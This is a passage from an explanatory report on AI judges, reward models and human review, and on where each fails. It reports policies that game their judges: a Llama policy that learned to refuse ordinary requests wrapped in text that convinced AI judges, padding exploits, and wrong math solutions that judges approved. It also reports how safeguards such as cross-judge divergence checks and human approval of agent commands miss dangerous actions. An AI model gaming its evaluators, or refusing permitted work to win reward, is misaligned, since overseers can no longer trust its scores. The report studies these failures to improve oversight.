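where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten open judges with a correlation of 0.21 were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models were worth 1.4. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the figure from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone.

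The evidence that AI judges share errors is mainly a reason against escalating cases from one AI judge to another. It doesn't show how well people would judge the same cases. If people don't tend to make the same mistakes as the models, they could correct errors that a stronger model would repeat, as long as they see those cases.

### When a model's own agreement misleads it

Another measure of a model's confidence is how often it gives the same answer when asked a question several times. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of using this agreement in place of correct answers in training. A model wrote several solutions to each math problem, and training rewarded those that reached the most common answer.

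The models improved at first and then collapsed. The most common answers became less accurate before each collapse, apparently because training strengthened the wrong ones along with the right ones. When the researchers removed the wrong answers from training, performance stayed stable.

They also tried correcting a limited number of the wrong answers. Choosing which ones to correct at random, or by how the model's answers were distributed, did not prevent the collapse. Choosing the ones where a correction would change the rewards the most did prevent it. For example, if six of eight solutions share a wrong answer and the other two are right, a correction reverses which solutions get rewarded. But calculating the change in rewards exactly requires already knowing the correct answer.

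Their practical method, CARE, therefore trains two small classifiers on the correct answers collected so far. One predicts whether the most common answer is right, and the other predicts how much a correction would change the rewards. Both use the model's internal activity, the lengths of its solutions and the spread of its answers. With correct answers for 20% of the problems, CARE consistently beat training on the most common answers alone. So signals from the model helped to find its errors, but only after the classifiers had been trained on trusted labels, and that training continued as the model changed.

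This is an extreme case, because the model was in effect judging itself. A separate judge doesn't change every time the policy does, so its errors won't necessarily grow in the same way.

### Errors the judge cannot see

A judge cannot detect some errors from the material it receives. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of someone who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The AI system retrieved three passages and answered that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. When the judge was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them stated a price of $100–$300 per square foot.

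Using a better judge hardly improved accuracy. The researchers tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, on claims that were supposed to follow from a source. They averaged each judge's accuracy on good claims with its accuracy on bad ones, so that guessing would score 50%. The best judge scored 58.7% without the source, while the worst scored 77.5% with it.

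The judge's confidence is unlikely to reveal errors like these, as with the clean-up command described earlier. The free-text results in *JEV-as-a-Judge* fit this explanation, since the judges were confident even though they had nothing to check the text against.

The judge may need only a small part of the missing information. In one test, a judge given the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of its ability to find errors. But developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information from the judge, as Anthropic does with file contents in Claude Code.

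Acting on reports from a judge with a blind spot can also make outputs worse. In one experiment, a model revised its answers using criticism from a judge that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements it met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without giving it any criticism raised the share from 84% to 87%.

### Why thresholds go out of date

A threshold that worked on an older policy's outputs may fail on a newer policy's. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained nine judges on math solutions written by older, weaker models and tested them on solutions from newer, stronger ones. Every judge was less accurate on the newer solutions, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training judges on the newer solutions instead raised accuracy on those solutions by up to 7.6 points. Almost all the judges also did worse on questions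 they had not seen in training, in one case by 10 points.

A 6.2-point drop would lower the accuracy of the confident verdicts in the earlier 10,000-case example from 96% to about 90%, more than doubling the number of confident errors. If the judge's confidence stayed the same, the developer would see no change in the escalated cases.

The drop in accuracy would do less harm if the judge became less confident on the unfamiliar outputs. It would then escalate more cases, and the developer would pay more but keep most of the accuracy. Singh and colleagues measured accuracy but not confidence, so their results don't show whether this happens. Their judges were also fairly small models with special training, and a large general-purpose judge may lose less accuracy. But none of the models they graded had been trained against the judge, and a model trained that way may have learned to make errors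 the judge confidently accepts.

The right threshold also depends on the task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, JEV had to escalate none of the cases on RewardBench, 11% on HaluEval and 90% on JudgeBench. Afrin and Shihab calibrated judges' confidence scores on one task, then applied the same adjustment to another. One standard adjustment did harm in 34% of these transfers. Fitting a simpler adjustment to 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%.

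They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without either labels from that task or assumptions about how it differs from the old one. Two tasks can have the same inputs and confidence scores but different right answers, so a developer can't tell from unlabeled data which of the two they have.

A confidence threshold may also stop working when the judge is replaced. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) found that, for recent GPT models, a judge's stated confidence is now a more robust signal than its word probabilities, contrary to the usual advice. A prompt that warned judges about overconfidence and made them argue both sides improved calibration. Newer models lost little accuracy with this prompt, but older ones lost a significant amount. A threshold is specific to one combination of judge, prompt, task and policy, so changing any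 of them is a reason to check it again.

### What would settle the question

The most direct test is to have people repeatedly judge a random sample of the AI judge's confident verdicts as the policy trains. If the error rate stays low, escalation is catching the errors it should. If the error rate rises while the judge accepts as many cases as before, confidence no longer reveals the errors. Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they tracked the accuracy of a model's most common answers during training, but they used math problems with known answers and did not track confident errors separately.

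The sample should include some unsure verdicts too, because confidence is useful only if confident and unsure verdicts have different error rates. The developer can draw the sample by sorting the cases into groups, as described earlier. Choi and colleagues show that this gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy even if the confidence scores used for sorting are badly calibrated.

Large changes in the error rate are cheaper to detect than small ones. As in the earlier audit example, 500 human labels can distinguish an error rate of 4% from one of 10%, and at $2 each they cost $1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 4% to 6%, a developer would need about 1,900 labels in each audit, which would cost nearly $4,000. The developer can also run the stronger judge on the same sample, for less than two cents a case, to see how many of the confident errors the two judges share.

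The human labels have to be very accurate, because confident errors are rare. If people wrongly label 5% of cases, an AI judge's true error rate of 4% will look like 8.6%. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a researcher rechecked 26 HaluEval answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently judged wrongly, and the evidence did not support the original label in 24 of them. A second person needs to recheck only the cases where the first person disagreed with the AI judge, which would be about 43 of the 500.

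## What AI labels do to a reward model during training

Developers usually measure an AI judge's error rate on a fixed set of responses. During training the responses change, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well, including responses the judge wrongly scores highly. A judge that errs on a few percent of cases at the start can therefore err on many more later. How much this matters depends largely on whether the judge's errors are random or systematic.

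### Noise and bias in the reward model

The formula that turns a gap between two scores into a probability is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose people prefer response A to response B with probability P, and random mistakes flip a share e of the labels. The share of labels in which A wins is then

(1 − 2e)P + e

If P is 0.8 and e is 0.1, A wins 74% of the time instead of 80%. As long as e is below 0.5, the better response still wins more often, so the reward model learns the right order.

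The reward model learns the wrong distances between responses. The gap between A and B comes out as 1.05 instead of 1.39. Large gaps shrink the most because no response can now win more than 90% of the time, so a true gap of 5 would come out as 2.1.

More labels make up for the information lost to random errors. If a fraction e of the labels are wrong, telling two similar responses apart takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without errors. That is 1.6 times as many when e is 10% and 4 times as many when it is 25%, which is affordable at a cent per label. With too few labels, random errors leave mistakes in the reward model, and a policy can exploit those too.

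More labels do not correct the AI judge's bias. Suppose A is better than B by 0.5 reward units, so people would choose A 62% of the time. B is 300 words longer, and the AI judge adds 0.2 units for every 100 words. B therefore gains 0.6 and scores 0.1 higher than A, so the judge chooses it slightly more than half the time. A thousand labels would give a rough estimate of that 0.1 and a million would give a very precise one, but the reward model would still rank B above A.

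### How training finds the bias

A bias like this can be hard to notice at first. If two typical responses from the untrained policy differ by 50 words, the longer one gets only an extra 0.1 units. In a close comparison, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%.

But a policy can lengthen its answers much more easily than it can improve them. Suppose training can improve the true quality of responses by at most 0.5 units, and every 100 words of padding lowers it by 0.1. With the judge's 0.2 bonus, each 100 words still raises the score by 0.1. A policy that improves as much as it can and adds 1,000 words of padding gains 1.5 units from the judge, while its true quality falls by 0.5. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how much padding the policy adds, but doesn't remove the incentive to add it.

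*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general case by modeling the judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias term and noise. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while the true reward stays flat or falls. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports the same tendency in systems that automatically rewrite prompts, where the search exploited the judge's errors instead of averaging them out.

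However, a policy can exploit only the errors it comes across. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes a judge built to accept any math answer that lacked the usual box around the result. In one run, the policy was exploiting this flaw by step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. In another, it produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the flaw. A short training run may therefore miss a loophole that a longer one would find.

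### Biases measured in AI judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, measured 12 biases in 18 judges, none newer than 2025. They started with pairs of responses that people had already compared. To test for a bias toward authority, for example, they had a model rewrite the worse response to include citations and remove any from the better one. Another model then discarded pairs in which the rewriting had changed which response was better. For biases such as position, they changed only the order of the responses or the surrounding text.

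The table shows how often a correct verdict became wrong. "Majority" means the prompt included the false claim that most people preferred the worse response.

| Judge | Length | Authority | Formatting | Majority | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 28.2% | 41.1% | 43.6% | 52.8% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 12.9% | 22.4% | 21.7% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
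| Kimi K2 | 13.0% | 5.8% | 12.2% | 22.6% | 25.4% | 12.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 5.6% | 13.7% | 8.8% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 10.6% | 17.6% | 15.1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 3.1% | 22.1% | 19.5% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 15.5% | 3.6% | 20.4% | – | – | 11.4% |

The last row is a reward model that scores one response at a time, so the majority and position tests don't apply to it.

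These figures probably exaggerate the bias of the better judges. Some verdicts also changed from wrong to right, so much of the flipping in these judges may be noise. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by more than 21 points.

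Accuracy was also a poor guide to bias. Two reward models based on the same Llama model were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one flipped 11% of its correct verdicts and the other 23%. A developer who compared only their accuracy would miss that one is much easier for a policy to exploit during training.

### When people rated the results

In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent used GPT-3.5 Turbo to label responses to 18,500 prompts, trained a reward model on the labels, and trained a 13-billion-parameter policy against the reward model. Human reviewers then compared the policy's responses with the starting model's on 240 prompts. They also marked each response as satisfactory or not, based on whether it was honest, harmless and actually helpful.

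| Policy | Satisfactory responses | Preferred to starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.9% | – |
| AI labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| AI labels, middle of training | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| AI labels, late in training | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Improved AI labels, middle of training | 65.0% | 56.9% |

By the middle of training, people preferred the new responses but found fewer of them satisfactory. The preference was mostly for style, such as more detail and longer explanations, often where the earlier answer was already satisfactory. Some of the added detail was false.

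The judge's accuracy helps explain this. It agreed with people on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of math problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, the latter no better than guessing. On math and multiple-choice questions, it tended to reward detail and style. For the improved labels, the researchers gave the judge the correct answers to these questions and had it separate right responses from wrong ones before comparing their reasoning. Agreement rose to 80% on math and 82% on multiple choice.

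The drop from 62.9% to 58.3% is only 11 responses out of 240, so it could be due to chance. But the average score on four standard tests also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4 after 360 steps, whereas it held steady with the improved labels. The experiment shows that labels from a weak judge, in this case one long out of date, can make a model less reliable while making it more popular. Nobody trained a policy on human labels for comparison, so it is unknown whether they would have avoided this problem.

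### Long training with a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the problem through training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy using rubrics for medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria for which the policy had just started getting credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three models on a separate panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged that the response had not met the criterion.

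GPT-4o mini wrongly credited about 10% of all criteria on the untrained policy's medical answers. Of the new credits in the first stretch of medical training, 39% were wrong, and that share later rose to 65%. On science questions, it rose from 63% to 75%. The error rates for all criteria and for new credits aren't directly comparable, but they illustrate how a judge with a modest average error rate can still have a high error rate on the behavior that training adds. With the stronger judge, 15–28% of new credits were wrong, and the share did not grow.

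Training with the weak judge eventually hurt scores on HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics from physicians. The scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, whereas scores with the strong judge were still rising at the end of training.

Even a strong judge could not make up for what the rubrics left out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Medical answers became more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The panel preferred the trained policy on 86% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it didn't.

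The panel consists of AI judges, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as people agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once.

A rubric can also stop providing a useful training signal. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), the policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and by step 600 all eight got full marks on 41% of prompts. The training method relies on differences between the eight scores, so the rubric no longer provided any signal on those prompts. Some responses had also gained credit by claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric.

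### Judges with similar test scores

Choosing the judge that agrees best with trusted labels can fail badly as a way to avoid these problems, as Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of correctness and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

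A 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason scored 88 out of 100 for agreement with the standard, GPT-OSS-120B, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 86. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge soon got nearly perfect scores from it, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

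With the reasoning judge, scores from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, but the researchers found that a Llama policy had learned to refuse ordinary requests and surround the refusal with text that convinced AI judges it was right. It did so in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. These useless answers beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public test with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The trick still worked after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to warn against it.

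This result shows that a common safeguard can fail. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects reward hacking by grading each version of the policy with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, and checking whether their scores diverge. This method catches a policy that fools only the training judge. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the policy fooled the stronger judge too, and both scores rose together.

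### Questions the judge cannot answer

With math problems, it is easy to check whether a judge has approved a wrong solution. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on grade-school problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for the smallest policy after 150 training steps.

| Judge | Share of solutions approved | Share actually correct |
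|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1B parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

During training, every judge approved more solutions, but none produced a lasting gain in accuracy. Judges that had more reliably scored right solutions above wrong ones before training later accepted a smaller share of wrong solutions. A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of that share, as the results for the two 7-billion-parameter judges show.

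The AI judges explain only part of the lack of progress. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of using an AI judge, the small policy still made no clear gain. A larger policy gained 5.4 points, which it had not done with any AI judge.

Some of the accepted mistakes were ordinary. For example, the best judge approved a solution that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but then added these up to 31 instead of 41.

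In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found a similar problem when a policy trained on its own verdicts. Its approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%, a gap of about 74 points. Accuracy was low because Zhou had prevented the policy from reasoning before it answered. When it was allowed to reason, it got 84% of problems right, and the gap was only about nine points. Approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so the danger is greatest on tasks the policy often fails.

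The most effective remedy was to have the judge commit to its own answer before using the policy's. This cut the approval rate for wrong answers from 72% to 1%. Telling the judge to recompute the solution, but not requiring it to commit to an answer first, did not help, apparently because the policy's answer influenced the calculation.

But the remedy requires a judge that can solve the problem. A judge that accepts only answers matching its own approves a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. According to the summary in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026), *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) found that judges that can't answer a question themselves struggle to assess whether an answer is correct without a reference answer. For such questions, a developer needs a reference answer or an expert.

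### A doubt about one kind of question

Yue and Vance's experiments show most directly why consistent errors matter more than scattered ones. In 814 training runs, they taught two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know." Various AI judges decided which answers were correct. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5.

When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, the model usually memorized that answer for that question alone. The researchers also built a grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. By the end of training, this grader accepted about 84% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions. It accepted only about 35% of the model's wrong answers to new questions, because the model had found no pattern it could apply to them.

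Patterns in a judge's errors did carry over to the model. One judge was slightly uncertain about the capitals of states that no longer exist. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, which fell below the strict threshold of about 98% that the researchers had set so that the model would learn to abstain. The judge rejected eleven of the model's twelve correct answers about such capitals in the training data. After training, on questions it hadn't seen, the model declined to name 98% of the former capitals it had previously answered correctly, though it still named present-day ones.

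To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the labels on those twelve answers by hand, out of 750 labels in total, and left everything else unchanged. With a more lenient threshold, the model refused 5% of former capitals when they accepted all twelve answers and 90% when they rejected all twelve.

Rejecting the same number of answers at random did much less harm. Two judges that accepted as many answers as the answer key led the Llama model to refuse about 40% of former-capital questions, while random rejections at the same rate led it to refuse 4–5%. With stricter thresholds, random rejections did more harm, because they taught the model to refuse questions in general. The errors here all went one way, which violates the Bradley–Terry calculation's assumption that errors go both ways.

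Overall accuracy and refusal rates did not reveal the lost category. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the loss either, because all five had the same doubt. The researchers recommend a check before training, which is to run the judge on answers the model very likely got right and count its rejections by type of question.

The model retained the knowledge. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know," it gave the right capital for about 94% of the questions it had refused to answer. They tested only short factual answers, so it remains uncertain how far the result extends to essays or advice.

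### Judges related to the policy

An AI judge may favor a policy that learned from the judge's own outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write responses to 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of responses, then had the three original models judge the students against each other.

The leakage score measures how much the two judges in a pair favor their own students. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over both judges.

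| Pair of judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in the two pairs that included Gemini and almost absent in the pair of GPT-4o and Llama, so being related does not always lead to favoritism. GPT-4o and Llama may have had similar preferences, in which case each would favor the other's student as much as its own.

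The students learned by imitating responses, and the judges only evaluated them afterward, so harm to a reward model is an inference, though a reasonable one. If a judge prefers the style of its own model family, its labels will teach a reward model to prefer that style, and the reward model will then reward the policy for moving toward it.

Choosing an unrelated judge helps only with errors that the two models don't share. In Zhou's experiment, the Qwen policy trained on its own verdicts, yet its wrong answers also became more convincing to other models. The share that a Gemma judge accepted rose from 76% to 92%, and the share that a Llama judge accepted rose from 48% to 57%. Requiring a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to all agree still let through 55% of the wrong answers.

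### Where AI labels do well

AI labels can still train a model well. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, AI labels matched human labels on summaries and helpfulness and beat them on harmlessness. An ordinary reader and a capable model can both judge these tasks well.

Training with a strong AI judge can also work better than training with a crude answer key. In Yue and Vance's study, the key for one question set accepted only certain wordings and rejected more than a third of the right answers. Training with this key lowered the Llama model's score on new questions from 61.1 to 59.8 out of 100. Training with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge and no key raised it to 65.2. Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right in the final test, which may have somewhat favored the model trained with it.

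Human labels would not remove the problem of bias either, because people also pass on their taste for length and flattery. Zhou cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that people sometimes preferred convincingly written responses to correct ones, and Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. The reviewers in the Tencent experiment preferred the more detailed policy even though fewer of its answers satisfied them. If they had supplied the training labels, the reward model might well have learned to favor detail somewhat too.

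Any advantage of human labels over AI labels must come from different or weaker biases. An expert who looks up the answer to a factual question has an obvious advantage over an AI judge that goes by how plausible a response sounds, but the advantage may be small or nonexistent on questions of tone.

### What predicts harm

Long training against a fixed judge is the best-supported warning sign, but no particular number of steps is safe. Wang's policies fooled their judges on a substantial share of wrong answers within 13 to 50 steps. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the persuasive refusals appeared only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a test at step 500 would have missed them.

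Difficult content is a second sign. The evidence is strong for math and multiple-choice questions that the judge can't reliably answer. For law, medicine and other specialist work, the medical and science rubrics provide some direct evidence, but AI models did the grading, so how much harm an expert would see is still partly a guess.

The danger of using a judge related to the policy is less certain, because the evidence comes mostly from evaluation and from a model judging itself. The benefit of fresh human labels is also less certain, because these experiments did not test whether collecting them during training would have prevented the harm. The experiments mostly used the AI judge's score directly as the reward. A separate reward model should also learn the judge's consistent preferences, but it could weaken some and add new mistakes. None of the experiments trained one policy on AI labels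 and another on human labels for equally long on difficult material, which is the comparison a developer would most like to see.

Fresh labels should still help, because training makes a bias easier to detect. In the earlier length example, untrained responses differed by about 50 words, and the judge's preference shifted close comparisons by 2.5 points. A developer would need about 3,100 human labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift. After the policy has added 1,000 words of padding, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the padded version of an answer 73% of the time, when they actually prefer it 27% of the time. Thirty labels would probably be enough to detect that error.

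Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a few human labels into a large set of AI labels does not generally correct the bias. If 5% of the labels came from people with no preference for length, the learned bonus would fall only from 0.20 to about 0.19 per 100 words. The developer has to give the human labels more weight than their share of the data, for example through the statistical correction described earlier.

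Padding is also easy to see. An arithmetic mistake in a fluent solution, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31, is harder to catch, and new labels from people who miss it would only confirm the judge's error.

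## Whether people judge well on the cases sent to them

Every view on how to divide the work depends on human judgments being better than AI judgments. In active learning, developers add human labels to the training data as corrections. In escalation, people make the final decision, and in an audit, their verdicts are the standard for measuring the AI judge's accuracy. A developer who leaves all the labeling to AI judges still relies on people to check how the judges apply the rules. If people do badly on the cases they receive, the developer may pay a hundred times as much for labels that are no better than the AI's.

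Many studies make this assumption by using stored labels instead of new human judgments, as RLTHF did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) treats existing expert labels as the truth, on the grounds that new recruits might be less qualified than the original experts. This is sensible for comparing AI models, but stored labels can't show how well the people who wrote them would judge a queue of only hard cases, or the two-hundredth approval request of the day.

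### Experts and crowds on hard cases

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, local student annotators were right 80.8% of the time and crowdworkers about 69%. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English did no better than the others (68.5% versus 69.0%), perhaps because they did not realize that the researchers meant expertise in linguistics. In the earlier escalation example, people had to be right on 70% of the 2,000 unsure cases for the developer to break even. At 69%, it would lose about $1,000 on human review, while at 80.8% it would gain about $10,800.

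Crowdworkers can also be worse at labeling than the model whose cases they receive. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 165 of them label the ten texts on which language models agreed most and the ten on which the models agreed least. By one measure, disagreement among the workers was 14 percentage points higher on the texts that divided the models. The workers also agreed with trained human coders less than the models did, so sending them the models' hard cases would probably have made the labels worse.

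People can judge poorly even after passing a qualification test. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) studied how people and language models mark errors and propaganda in texts. Crowdworkers had to pass such a test, but the researchers judged only 45.3% of the 108 human annotations they checked to be correct, compared with 49.5% for language models.

Experts judge better than non-experts on some hard tasks but hardly better on others. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), one crowdworker sometimes found a reply dismissive while another found it validating. Experts never contradicted each other like this on the same conversations. But in *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), people scoring essays were right only about 52% of the time, and the experts were barely more accurate than the contractors.

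Expertise probably helps most when the answer depends on a fact or a shared standard, and least when it depends on how strict the rater is. Before paying expert rates, a developer can test whether experts do better by giving experts and non-experts the same 100 hard cases and comparing their judgments with trusted answers.

### How the mix of cases changes the answers

Even a skilled person's accuracy can depend on what else is in the queue. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that methods for passing cases to people can produce queues dominated by one type of case. When they made one type of galaxy image rare in a model's training data, the model became unsure about that type, and those images made up about 90% of the queue under two of the three methods they tested.

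They then had 226 people sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or not smooth. Some saw an equal mix, and others saw a queue in which 90% of the images were of one type. People were less accurate on whichever type was common. They correctly identified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% in the equal mix and 62% when these were the majority. Most images in a lopsided queue are of the common type, so average accuracy was about 65% there, compared with 75% in the equal mix. The overall difference between the queues was not statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy on the common type was very clear.

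Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a mix of answers and began to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times in a row. In the lopsided queues, people who switched answers after a long run were more often wrong.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, describe the opposite error. Students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, because people tend to answer "no" more readily when "yes" is rarely correct.

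The two results may differ because the participants had different expectations. Epping and colleagues' students knew the share of cancerous cells in advance, whereas nobody told the galaxy sorters that their queue was unbalanced. Either way, a person's accuracy on a balanced test poorly predicts their accuracy on an escalation queue. The cell experiment seems closer to the task of approving an AI agent's actions, where nearly every request is harmless and reviewers know it.

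### A dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest test of people approving an agent's actions comes from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about automatic approval in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. They worked in a test environment and approved the agent's actions as it worked. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm.

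Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands the check missed, so blocking a command when either flagged it would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. If people's errors had been independent of the check's, people would have caught about 16.

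In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in a thousand were dangerous, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic contrasts the 97% figure with plans, which Claude presents before starting work and users reject 39% of the time. People evidently read plans and push back on them, though many rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger they noticed.

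Many users no longer review each command. Anthropic reports that 62% have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a developer shouldn't treat them as a considered preference. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of the 105, users had allowed actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do.

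#### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to prefer automatic approval, which lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers were working on other people's code, so a mistake would not have harmed them. Someone whose own database was at risk might check more carefully and would know which files matter. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which may partly explain the fall from 17% to 5%.

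In its March 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and its August announcement still advises users to review changes to such infrastructure themselves. The check missed a far larger share of dangerous actions in the independent stress test by Ji and colleagues, so the 89% figure does not hold in general.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. But an AI model graded the harm, and users may choose manual approval for riskier work.

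Two smaller independent studies found that people did better than in Anthropic's trial but still approved many actions they should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven. The one they approved most often was a harmless call to the airport, and they blocked about 68% of the other six.

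In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, they approved 55% of the bad requests.

These sessions were short, and bad requests made up 39% of the total in one study and 50% in the other. A tester in Anthropic's trial saw one bad request, possibly after dozens of harmless ones. The three studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause, but the pattern fits what Epping and colleagues found about rare cases. It suggests that short tests with many bad requests overstate how well people judge in real use.

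### Confirmation bias

Fatigue can't explain all the errors, because people with plenty of time can also fail to correct an AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) began *Confirmation Bias* by reanalyzing an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, which seemed to show that ordinary conversation helps people supervise a model.

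Recchia and colleagues found that, on factual knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages on average (4.5 versus 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. The researchers suggest that many people simply gave the answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model's answers on the rest can score higher than either would alone, without anyone checking an answer. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40% of the questions and would score 55% alone by guessing among four options on the rest. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Together they score 40% + 0.6 × 70%, or 82%. But once the model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing to the score and can't detect any of the model's remaining errors.

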